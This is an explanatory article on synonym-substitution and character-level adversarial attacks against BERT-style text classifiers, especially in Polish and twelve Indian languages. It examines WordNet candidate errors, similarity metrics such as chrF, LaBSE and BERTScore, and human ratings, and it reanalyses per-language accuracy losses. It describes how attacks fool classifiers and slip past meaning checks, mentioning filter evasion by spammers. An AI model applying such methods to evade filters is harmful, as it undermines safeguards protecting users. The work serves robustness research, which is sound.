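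Attackers working in English can easily overlook this step because common lookup software automatically removes regular endings such as "-s" and "-ed", and the English data in the Open Multilingual Wordnet include irregular forms such as "buffaloes".

### Synonyms that belong to another sense

The Hindi word *phal* can mean "fruit" or "result", and *pariṇām* is a synonym only in the second sense. An attack that pools synonyms from all of a word's senses can turn "the fruit was fresh" into "the result was fresh". The new sentence is grammatical, so a grammar checker would accept it.

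Verbs are especially risky to replace because they tend to have more senses than nouns. In English, according to WordNet's *wnstats* page, a verb has 2.17 senses on average and a noun 1.24. Among words with more than one sense, the averages are 3.57 and 2.79. The Polish verb *stawiać* has 25 senses, including building a house and buying someone a beer. An attack that pools them takes synonyms from 25 synsets when only one matches the sentence. The Polish WordNet's builders consider wrong divisions between senses its main source of mistakes, so some of the 25 may overlap.

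Searching for surface forms also causes errors. The Polish word *piła* means "saw", but it is also the past tense of "drink" with a female subject. In *Ona piła kawę*, "She was drinking coffee", a search for the exact string finds the noun. A lemmatiser that takes account of the sentence would find the verb instead, but choosing among the verb's senses would still require a program for word-sense disambiguation, which picks the sense that fits the context.

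Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word can inflate the success rate, because they may be more likely than true synonyms to change the label. Sorting the candidates by similarity, as in the Indian-language study, doesn't remove them, because it compares each candidate only with the original word, and *pariṇām* is similar to one sense of *phal*.

### Replacements with the wrong ending

A WordNet returns dictionary forms. Even in English, this can cause errors: a lookup of "films" returns "movie", which turns "two films" into "two movie". Polish requires more care, because adjectives and past-tense verbs have to agree with the noun. *Samochód*, "car", is masculine, while *auto*, an everyday synonym, is neuter. "The new car was expensive" is *Nowy samochód był drogi*, but with *auto* every word changes, giving *Nowe auto było drogie*. If an attack swaps only the noun, an inflection tool that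 adjusts only the replacement would not fix the sentence, because *auto* is already in the right form and the errors are in the words around it.

Searching for surface forms has the accidental advantage that replacements more often fit without being inflected, because the search finds only words already spelled like a dictionary form. An attacker who adds a lemmatiser without an inflection tool can find more words, but more of the replacements will be ungrammatical.

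Such errors also make the comparison with character-level attacks harder to interpret. If a synonym with the wrong ending fools a classifier, the cause may be the new word or the bad grammar, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between them. An experimenter could separate the two effects by attacking the same texts with correctly and incorrectly inflected versions of the same synonyms.

### Hypernyms, parts and other relations

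Some attacks go beyond synonyms by following the relations between synsets. For *samochód* ("car"), CLARIN-PL's *plWordNet* page gives "road vehicle" as the more general concept and lists parts such as the engine, the chassis and the windscreen washer. Replacing "car" with "road vehicle" in "I bought a car" loses detail but leaves the statement true. Replacing it with a hyponym such as "taxi" adds a claim that may be false. Replacing it with a meronym, or part, such as "engine" describes a different purchase, since someone who bought an engine did not necessarily buy a car.

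Even replacing a word with a hypernym can change the correct answer when the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. If both sentences are "He is driving a car", the second follows from the first. If an attacker replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the first sentence only, the second no longer follows, so the classifier should change its answer.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues replace words with synonyms, hypernyms, meronyms and other related words from the Polish WordNet, and report the results together. In one of their examples, a contract clause says that the client accepts "these" terms. The attack changed *niniejszy* ("this" or "the present") to *następujący* ("the following"), and the model changed its judgement of whether the clause was abusive. Both adjectives point to a set of terms, but not necessarily the same one. The attack's success rates therefore show how Polish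 models respond to related words in general, not to synonyms alone.

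## Measures that check whether meaning is preserved

An attack may test hundreds of altered texts before one changes the label. That is too many for a person to check, so attackers rely on automatic scores. Ghosh and colleagues used the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, chrF, BERTScore and phonetic similarity. Attacks on English text often also require a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, and some attacks limit the share of words that may change.

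### Shared characters: chrF

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 to compare machine translations with human ones. It measures how many short character sequences two texts have in common. For each length from one to six characters, precision is the share of the altered text's sequences that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the altered text. Averaging over the six lengths gives $P$ and $R$, which combine into

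$$\mathrm{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The usual setting is $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight, and most implementations ignore spaces.

A synonym attack might change "The film is not good" to "The movie is not good", which means the same. A character-level attack might change one letter of the original and produce "The film is now good", which means nearly the opposite. The table shows how many sequences match.

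| Sequence length | "now": precision and recall | "movie": precision | "movie": recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 17 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 15 |
| 3 | 11 of 14 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 14 |
| 4 | 9 of 13 | 6 of 14 | 6 of 13 |
| 5 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 11 |
| Average | 0.735 | 0.521 | 0.559 |

The version that changes "not" to "now" has a chrF score of 0.74, and the version that changes "film" to "movie" has a score of 0.55. By this measure, the version that reverses the verdict is closer to the original than the one that preserves it. Both scores rise with the length of the text. In a 100-letter review, changing "not" to "now" would give a score of about 0.96, high enough to pass almost any limit, and changing "film" to "movie" would give about 0.93.

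The same bias appears in the Indian-language study. The table averages the study's figures over the twelve languages, for product reviews and the encoder IndicBERTv2. The only character changes it includes are those that replace a letter with a similar-sounding one.

| | Synonyms | Sound-alike characters |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 11.3% | 17.8% |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| chrF | 0.862 | 0.878 |
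| BERTScore | 0.967 | 0.958 |

The character-level attack changed more than 1.5 times as many words as the synonym attack, yet its chrF was higher. chrF is still useful for limiting how different a text looks, but it can't show whether a synonym preserves the meaning.

### Sentence embeddings: LaBSE

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, called a sentence embedding. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

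$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Many English attacks check meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder. For other languages, a common choice is LaBSE (Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding), which Google researchers trained on pairs of translations in 109 languages so that a sentence and its translation would have similar vectors. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen et al., 2025), a study of attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers, uses LaBSE because it is much stronger than earlier encoders on non-English text.

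An encoder can give "film" and "movie" similar vectors, while chrF gives the pair a low score because the words share few letters. But like ordinary word vectors, an encoder's vectors can also be similar for opposites such as "good" and "bad", because people use these words in the same contexts.

A sentence embedding also reflects all the words that did not change. Suppose, as a simplification, that an encoder just averages word vectors of equal length, and that the ten words of a text have unrelated vectors. If the attacker replaces one word with another whose cosine similarity to it is $s$, the similarity of the two texts is

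$$\frac{9 + s}{10}$$

A synonym with $s = 0.8$ gives 0.98, an antonym with $s = 0.6$ gives 0.96, and an unrelated word gives 0.90. In a text of 20 words, the three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. Real encoders combine words in more complicated ways, but they also give high scores to texts that share most of their words.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee tested whether sentence encoders detect substitutions that change meaning. They took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced between one and ten words in each with a single type of substitute, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words. The Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms, and even texts with several random common words mostly scored above 0.80. Two encoders fine-tuned on human similarity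 ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, but the encoders tested could not reliably tell a synonym in the right sense from one in the wrong sense. The study did not include LaBSE. Its training on translations doesn't obviously prepare it for the task, because telling a translation from unrelated sentences rarely requires noticing a single changed word.

LaBSE's scores are also harder to interpret in a language it was not trained on. Bodo is not among its 109 languages, yet Bodo reviews had the highest LaBSE similarity of the twelve languages after the sound-alike changes, at 0.97 compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the others. The attack changed slightly fewer words in Bodo, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely explanation is that LaBSE's vectors carry little information about individual Bodo words, so changing a word barely moves them.

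### Matching tokens: BERTScore

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. An encoder gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text. For an original with tokens $x_i$ and an altered text with tokens $\hat{x}_j$, recall is

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the original. Precision is the same average taken over the altered text, and the final score is usually $2PR/(P+R)$.

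The pairing works even when the word order changes, which matters for paraphrases but not for an attack that replaces words in place. In such an attack, most tokens pair with themselves and score close to 1. The replaced word pairs with its replacement or another similar token, and even an antonym in the same position may be very similar. The scores therefore fall within a narrow range. For synonyms in the Indian-language product reviews, the average for each language is between 0.959 and 0.978.

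### Sound, part of speech and the number of changed words

The phonetic measure in the Indian-language study comes from the Indic NLP Library. It compares characters by phonetic features such as voicing and aspiration, the puff of air that distinguishes *ph* from *p*. A sound-alike change therefore scores high even if it produces a different word, as when Hindi *pal* ("moment") becomes *phal* ("fruit"). A good synonym usually sounds nothing like the original, so the measure is useless for synonym attacks, and Ghosh and colleagues report it only for sound-alike changes.

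Part-of-speech matching is a yes-or-no check. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack discards candidates whose label differs from the original word's. This prevents some ungrammatical sentences but still allows swaps that change the meaning, such as "good" for "bad", which are both adjectives, or "motorbike" for "ride", which can both be nouns. The version of TextFooler in TextAttack also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The check requires a reliable tagger for the language.

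A limit on the share of changed words needs no language tools. For their word-level attack on Bangla, Ahmed and colleagues set it at 20% of the tokens and also required a LaBSE similarity of at least 0.7. This limit stops an attack from rewriting the whole text, but it can still allow a one-word change that alters the meaning, such as "not" to "now". The same percentage also allows different amounts of change in different languages. In the Indian-language reviews, 20% would be six words in Hindi but three or four in Malayalam, which has longer words.

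### How a similarity threshold works

A high similarity threshold keeps the altered text close to the original but leaves the attack fewer candidates, so the success rate falls. The right value depends on the encoder and on how much text it compares. Chiang and Lee list the settings of several English attacks, including BAE, which takes its candidates from a masked language model. Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler.

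| Attack | Lowest similarity of words | Lowest similarity of texts | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | none | none | nothing |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or lower | the whole text with the original |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15 words with the original |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | 15 words with the previous version |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15 words with the original |

The minimum word similarity of 0.5 for TextFooler is lower than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues give in their paper. The 15-word window contains the changed word and seven words on either side. A short window makes the check stricter because fewer unchanged words raise the score. BAE compares each new version only with the previous one, so its threshold is less strict than it looks. Ten small changes could each pass even if together they move the text far from the original.

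Ghosh and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 after trying several values, to balance the success rate against how noticeable the changes were. They don't say which of their scores it applies to. For synonyms in product reviews, the average LaBSE similarity ranged from 0.923 in Assamese to 0.961 in Malayalam, and the lowest average chrF was 0.827. If the threshold had rejected many candidates, more of the accepted texts would probably have scored just above 0.6, but with averages this high, few could have. In the simplified encoder above, the attacker would have to replace 8 of 20 words with completely unrelated ones to lower the similarity to 0.6, while the synonym attack changed about 11% of the words. So the threshold probably restricted the choice of synonyms very little. Native speakers rated only the character changes, so nobody checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

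### Thresholds that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues set their thresholds by asking people. They took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one, next to its original, to ten online workers. The workers rated the statement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and examples from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had obtained better ratings by asking whether two texts were "similar". People tend to answer yes to that question when most of the words are the same.

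They then asked workers about pairs of words and chose 0.9 as the minimum word similarity. With that limit, they generated examples at five thresholds for text similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted uses both thresholds and the grammar checker LanguageTool. The results for BERT were as follows.

| Texts | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
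|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Removing the word threshold raised the attack success rate the most, to between 52.9% and 87.1% depending on the data. Removing the text threshold raised it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

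Some of the examples lost in this drop may have been valid, because a strict threshold also removes good synonyms, many of which have a word similarity below 0.9. Chiang and Lee later found that inflected forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold can therefore remove synonyms while keeping changes such as "vote" to "voted", so the success rates for TFAdjusted may be lower than those of an attack that used every valid synonym.

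They may also be too high, because LanguageTool misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted had benefited from these missed errors. One of its successful attacks changed "Vote" to "Voted" in the headline "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Vote".

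### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee checked whether the replacements were synonyms at all. They examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT news classifier, which replaced 26,600 words. A program chose the WordNet sense that each original word had in its sentence, and Chiang and Lee checked whether the replacement belonged to the synset (set of synonyms) for that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements did. Another 75.4% matched a different sense of the word, and 3.8% were related forms of the word itself, such as another tense. In a more detailed count in the appendix, 16.2% were true synonyms and 6.7% fell into none of these groups.

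One of the attacked stories reported that the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko had been poisoned. PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", and it replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed Yushchenko's blood. "Blood" and "lineage" share a synset because both can mean ancestry, but here "blood" means the bodily fluid.

The percentages are approximate because programs that choose word senses often make mistakes, and WordNet's senses can be so close that a synonym from the "wrong" one still fits. But even if the true share were twice as high, most replacements would not be synonyms in context. PWWS also replaced 6.4 words per text on average, so the errors accumulate. If each replacement independently had a 40% chance of being right, a text with six replacements would have only about a 0.4% chance of having them all right.

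The other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed and counted how many were synonyms for the word's sense in the sentence. TextFooler's embedding space supplied an average of 0.22 such synonyms per word, and BERT supplied 0.08 when the word was hidden and 0.14 when it was visible. WordNet didn't list most of the other candidates as synonyms, antonyms or related forms. Some of these may still have been acceptable, since WordNet doesn't list every word that fits a sentence.

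A word-similarity threshold catches some invalid substitutions but not others. Chiang and Lee, who studied only English, measured how well such a threshold separates true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 for antonyms, because the word vectors had been adjusted to push antonyms apart, but only 0.627 for synonyms of the word in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 for related forms of the word, which is worse than chance.

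### What human readers and language models found

Other studies with human judges also found that many attacks change the meaning, but how many depends on what the judges have to decide. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, combined human ratings of single replacements with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They also brought the attacks' success rates below 5% by adding a processing step to defend the classifier.

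Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, gave 378 adults a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The participants' answers matched the official label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews, with large differences between attacks. So the attacks often changed what people understood, but readers also disagreed with the official label of about one original in nine.

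| Attack | Altered reviews that readers labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original reviews, for comparison | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

Readers' accuracy in labelling TextFooler's altered reviews is not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals, even though the workers in Morris and colleagues' study were on average unsure whether its changes preserved the meaning. A reader can recognise a negative review without being able to tell exactly what it originally said. Guessing between two labels gives the right answer half the time, so the 55.4% accuracy for BAE suggests that readers often had little idea what its altered reviews meant.

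Newer attacks can also score well on automatic measures without preserving meaning. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) did well on automatic scores but came last among the competing teams when people judged the texts. The judges found that 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All the judged texts came from one fact-checking dataset, and nearly all targeted a classifier already trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes. The attack also deletes words, which probably accounts for much of the nonsense.

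Some researchers now replace the encoder with a large language model. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 10, and the attack revises any text that scores too low. A higher threshold still leaves fewer successes within a fixed number of revisions. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a small language model to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing and compares its answers with human ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. A human rating of 4 out of 5 counts as the same meaning, though it allows minor differences. The pairs come from a general collection rather than from attacks, so good results on them don't guarantee that a model will detect a wrong-sense synonym chosen to fool a classifier.

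Similarity measures can also miss changes to names. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) found that all the attacks it compared replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, and describes this as a possible flaw of relying on embedding similarity alone. In one of its examples, "Congress" becomes "Senate". The altered text reads naturally and is still about American politics, but it names the wrong body.

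### Four standards for a valid change

Papers often call an altered text "valid" or "meaning-preserving" without specifying which of four standards applies. The strictest is true synonymy, which requires the new word to mean the same as the old one in its sentence. The second, grammaticality, requires only that the change add no errors. The third requires the correct label to stay the same, so a person should still give the text the same answer. The fourth is that readers don't notice the text has been altered. The judgements in the table are informal, but they show that a text can easily meet one standard and fail another.

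| Change | True synonym | Grammatical | Same correct label | Likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" to "movie" in a review | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Congress" to "Senate" in the news | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" | no | yes | yes | no |
| "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" in a headline | no | no | yes | no |
| "not" to "now" in "The film is not good" | no | yes | no | yes |
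| "why" to "wherefore", when the task is to tell modern from older English | yes | yes | no | no |

The last example comes from Morris and colleagues, who point out that preserving the meaning usually, but not always, preserves the correct label. Their own list of requirements includes preserving meaning, keeping the grammar correct and not arousing suspicion, but it requires overlap between the original and altered texts instead of an unchanged label.

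Automatic scores don't correspond neatly to any of the four. LaBSE and BERTScore come closest to measuring meaning, but they measure how related two texts are, so they can give a high score when "Senate" replaces "Congress", even though the meaning has changed. chrF comes closer to measuring whether a reader would notice a change, but it gives even obvious misspellings a high score. The best way to find out whether people notice changes is to test them directly. In Morris and colleagues' study, workers judged 57% of the short reviews altered by TextFooler to be computer-altered, but also 19% of the originals. In the larger study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers judged 60.3% of altered texts to be computer-altered and could point to about half of the changed words.

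### Is an unchanged label enough?

There is a good case for requiring only that the correct label stay the same, since a sentiment classifier's task is just to tell praise from criticism. If people still read "Gargantuan character interaction" as praise and the classifier calls it negative, the classifier is wrong, however odd the phrase. Real users also write odd phrases, especially in a second language. A spammer trying to evade a filter needs a message that still works, even if the substituted words aren't true synonyms. By this standard, most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment are real classifier errors, since readers labelled its altered reviews almost as well as the originals.

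The correct label is known only for the original text. Checking whether it still fits the altered text requires human readers, because a program that could reliably label altered texts would be a better classifier than the one under attack. Most attacks on languages other than English produce far too many texts for people to check. Without this check, an experimenter may count a correct answer as a mistake. Readers gave about a quarter of the PWWS reviews a label that differed from the official one, so some of the classifier's new answers were presumably right. If the altered text is nonsense, it has no correct label, and any answer the classifier gives is arbitrary.

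Even a confirmed error doesn't show what caused it, so the claim that classifiers fail when people choose a different word for the same thing must be tested with real synonyms in grammatical sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that if people read a system's output, an attack on that system must also convince them. For example, a phishing email full of strange words may get past the filter but fail to deceive its recipients.

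Having people confirm that the label is unchanged seems enough to show that one classifier makes mistakes in one language, but comparing languages requires more. The Indian-language attack had far more candidates per word in Hindi than in Tamil. If it pooled synonyms from all of a word's senses, the Hindi candidates probably included many more words in the wrong sense. Some of the extra success in Hindi could then come from texts whose meaning had changed. Human ratings of whether the synonym texts kept their meaning in each language would show how much.

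## Accuracy losses in twelve Indian languages

When Ghosh and colleagues attacked product reviews with synonyms from IndoWordNet, the average accuracy of IndicBERTv2 fell from 0.937 to 0.469. The attack overturned 83% of the originally correct answers in Hindi but only 17% in Tamil. Tamil reviews may really be harder to attack, or the attack may have had too few Tamil synonyms to try.

### Reviews, paraphrases and inference

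The study uses three tasks from IndicXTREME, a set of tests that Doddapaneni and colleagues built for Indian languages. The sentiment task has 1,000 reviews in each of the twelve languages. Annotators wrote the reviews in English about real products, and translators translated each one into every language. Because all the languages share the same reviews, differences between them can't be due to one language having easier reviews.

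In the paraphrase task, the model classifies whether two sentences have the same meaning. Annotators wrote one paraphrase and one non-paraphrase for each of 1,001 translated sentences, which gives 2,002 pairs per language. The task covers ten of the twelve languages, all except Tamil and Bodo.

In the inference task, the model decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The task has 5,010 pairs, machine-translated from English, in each of the eleven languages other than Bodo. When Doddapaneni and colleagues described the tests, annotators had corrected some of the translations but had not yet checked any in Gujarati, Punjabi or Tamil.

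Ghosh and colleagues tested four encoders with character changes but only IndicBERTv2 with synonym substitutions. They chose it because it performed consistently, was robust to character changes and covered the most Indian languages. They ran each experiment three times but don't report how much the results varied.

The starting accuracy of 93.7% is higher than the 88.3% that Doddapaneni and colleagues measured for the same encoder. Their figure rose to 92.5% when they picked the best version of the fine-tuned model using reviews in the target language instead of English. A similar choice may explain the difference.

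### Losses on product reviews

The table lists the languages from lowest to highest accuracy after the attack. The attack success rates can be calculated from the two accuracy columns.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed | Candidates per word | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.957 | 0.160 | 0.83 | 11.2% | 10.8 | 98.5 |
| Bodo | 0.859 | 0.262 | 0.69 | 12.0% | 3.0 | 38.8 |
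| Odia | 0.932 | 0.265 | 0.72 | 13.4% | 3.9 | 49.5 |
| Gujarati | 0.943 | 0.269 | 0.71 | 12.3% | 6.0 | 70.8 |
| Punjabi | 0.950 | 0.318 | 0.67 | 9.8% | 3.9 | 61.2 |
| Assamese | 0.931 | 0.415 | 0.55 | 12.5% | 3.4 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 0.955 | 0.513 | 0.46 | 12.7% | 2.1 | 40.8 |
| Marathi | 0.947 | 0.569 | 0.40 | 12.4% | 2.5 | 40.2 |
| Kannada | 0.938 | 0.624 | 0.33 | 12.6% | 3.2 | 44.9 |
| Telugu | 0.948 | 0.673 | 0.29 | 9.4% | 1.6 | 32.9 |
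| Malayalam | 0.939 | 0.771 | 0.18 | 7.9% | 1.9 | 29.7 |
| Tamil | 0.948 | 0.791 | 0.17 | 9.2% | 1.1 | 27.5 |

These figures are from the version published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the December 2024 preprint, Ghosh and colleagues report the same accuracies after the attack, but the accuracies before it differ by at most 0.003. For example, the preprint's accuracy for Hindi before the attack is 0.955.

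The published version also adds human ratings of the reviews altered by synonym substitution, but only for Hindi and Bengali. Three native speakers of each language judged 50 reviews. In Hindi, their majority verdict matched the official label for all the originals and 88% of the altered reviews. In Bengali, it matched for 92% of the originals and 82% of the altered reviews. Grammar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by about half a point in both languages.

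These ratings suggest that most of the Hindi losses are real errors. Even if the correct label had changed in 12% of all the Hindi reviews and the classifier had predicted the new label every time, its true accuracy after the attack would be 0.28 instead of 0.16, still far below the 0.957 it scored before the attack.

The raters also scored how similar each altered review was to its original, from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Hindi averaged 0.897 and Bengali 0.832. Hindi had five times as many candidates per word, but this did not appear to make its altered reviews less faithful to the original meaning. The evidence is weak because each language had 50 reviews and different raters.

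### Languages with more candidates lost more accuracy

The languages with the most candidates mostly have the largest accuracy losses. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Ghosh and colleagues don't report this correlation, so the value that follows is a new calculation from their published figures.

Rank the twelve languages from the most candidates to the fewest, then from the lowest accuracy after the attack to the highest. Hindi comes first in both lists and Tamil last in both. If $d_i$ is the difference between a language's two ranks and $n$ the number of languages, the agreement is

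$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 46}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.84$$

The correlation between the number of candidates and accuracy is −0.84. It is negative because the second list starts with the lowest accuracy. A value of −1 would mean that accuracy fell every time the number of candidates rose.

Bodo alone contributes 25 of the 46 in the sum of squared rank differences, since it ranks seventh by candidates but second by accuracy. Without Bodo, the correlation is −0.95. Part of the mismatch is due to Bodo's lower starting accuracy. If accuracy is replaced by the attack success rate, which accounts for starting accuracy, the correlation across all twelve languages is 0.90.

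Among the seven Indo-Aryan languages alone, the correlation between the number of candidates and accuracy is still −0.93, so the pattern does not seem to be only a difference between one language family with many candidates and another with few.

### What the supply of synonyms could explain

A correlation doesn't show how large a gap the supply of candidates could create. A deliberately crude model gives some idea. Assume that IndicBERTv2 is equally robust in every language, so that each synonym has the same small chance $p$ of overturning a correct answer, independently of the others. A review with $w$ words and $c$ candidates per word offers $wc$ synonyms, and the expected attack success rate is

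$$1 - (1-p)^{wc}$$

Setting $p$ to 0.008 gives about the right result for Tamil, and the table uses the same value for the other languages. The last column shows how much text in each language is in the collection Doddapaneni and colleagues used to train the encoder.

| Language | Synonyms per review | Expected success rate | Actual success rate | Training text, million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
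| Hindi | 325 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 6,107 |
| Gujarati | 158 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 901 |
| Punjabi | 116 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 732 |
| Odia | 92 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 122 |
| Assamese | 81 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 67 |
| Bodo | 67 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| Kannada | 64 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 875 |
| Marathi | 57 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 795 |
| Bengali | 50 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 926 |
| Malayalam | 36 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 931 |
| Telugu | 35 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 731 |
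| Tamil | 23 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 476 |

The model fits well despite having only one adjustable number. In most languages, the expected rate is within ten percentage points of the actual one. The exceptions are Bodo, Odia and Bengali, where the attack did clearly better than the model predicted from the available synonyms.

The assumptions are certainly wrong in detail. Replacing "terrible" with a synonym is far more likely to change a prediction than replacing "box", and the real attack combines several replacements. The candidate averages are also uncertain, because they probably cover only the words that the attack tried to replace. In the character-level results, the average word length for the same Tamil reviews is 8.05, 7.93 or 7.84 characters depending on the attack, which would be impossible if the average always covered every word. Still, under these assumptions, a gap as wide as the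 one between Hindi and Tamil could arise even if the encoder were equally robust in both languages.

### Are Dravidian languages more robust?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) are the most robust to synonym substitution, as they are to character changes. Accuracy after the synonym attack is indeed higher in these four languages, averaging 0.715 compared with 0.358 in the seven Indo-Aryan languages. But the attack also had fewer candidate substitutes to choose from in the Dravidian languages, with 1.9 per word compared with 4.7 in the Indo-Aryan ones.

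The attack success rate averages 24% in the Dravidian languages and 62% in the Indo-Aryan ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. The crude model, which assumes equal robustness, predicts 27% and 56%, a gap of 30 points. By this rough estimate, shorter reviews and fewer synonyms could account for more than three quarters of the Dravidian languages' apparent advantage.

They attribute the character-level results to the length of Dravidian words, arguing that changing one character leaves most of a long word intact. That explanation doesn't apply to synonym substitution either, because a synonym replaces the whole word, however long it is.

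Dravidian languages may keep some advantage even after accounting for the number of candidates per word. Kannada is the strongest evidence, because it had more candidates per word than Marathi or Bengali and still kept more of its accuracy (0.624, compared with 0.569 for Marathi and 0.513 for Bengali). Malayalam had about as many candidates as Bengali, yet it ended at 0.771. Dravidian reviews are shorter, which gives the attacker fewer words to replace, but a difference of four or five words seems too small to explain the whole gap.

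Word endings also complicate the comparison. The attack probably looked up words exactly as written and so missed many inflected Dravidian words. The low success rate in Tamil may therefore be due more to the attacker's tools than to the encoder's robustness.

### Review length, training text and Bodo

Longer reviews give an attacker more words to replace, and languages with longer reviews tended to lose more accuracy. The rank correlation between review length and accuracy after the attack is −0.74. Languages with longer reviews also tend to have more candidates per word, with a correlation of 0.76, so the two effects are hard to separate with only twelve languages. The partial correlation with accuracy after the attack is −0.63 for candidates per word, holding length constant, and −0.30 for length, holding candidates per word constant.

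Hindi and Punjabi can be compared more directly because both are Indo-Aryan, their reviews average 30 words, and their starting accuracies are almost equal. Accuracy fell to 0.160 in Hindi, which had 10.8 candidates per word, and to 0.318 in Punjabi, which had 3.9. Hindi also had eight times as much training text, but this evidently didn't prevent the larger drop.

Across the twelve languages, the amount of training text has almost no correlation with accuracy after the attack (0.08). But Hindi has by far the most training text as well as the most candidates, which may obscure a real benefit from more training text. Without Hindi, the correlation is 0.40. The attack also did better than the crude model predicts in Odia, Assamese and Bodo, the three languages with the least training text. Bengali doesn't fit this explanation, since it has more training text than any of the others except Hindi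 and Malayalam.

Bodo is the clearest sign that the number of available synonyms doesn't fully explain the accuracy losses. It had slightly fewer candidates per word than Kannada, but the attack overturned 69% of the model's correct answers in Bodo, compared with 33% in Kannada. The encoder was trained on only 2.5 million tokens of Bodo, about one for every 2,400 tokens of Hindi, and its accuracy on Bodo was the lowest even before the attack. It probably represents many Bodo words poorly, so replacing a familiar word with a rarer synonym may leave it with little usable information. Bodo is also the only Sino-Tibetan language in the study, so its results don't support conclusions about the whole family.

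### Paraphrases and inference

For the two tasks with sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues attacked each sentence of a pair separately. The table gives accuracy before the attack and after changes to one sentence or the other.

| Language | Paraphrase, before | First sentence changed | Second sentence changed | Inference, before | Premise changed | Hypothesis changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
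| Hindi | 0.498 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.718 | 0.200 | 0.075 |
| Gujarati | 0.723 | 0.287 | 0.233 | 0.735 | 0.334 | 0.251 |
| Punjabi | 0.543 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.738 | 0.353 | 0.258 |
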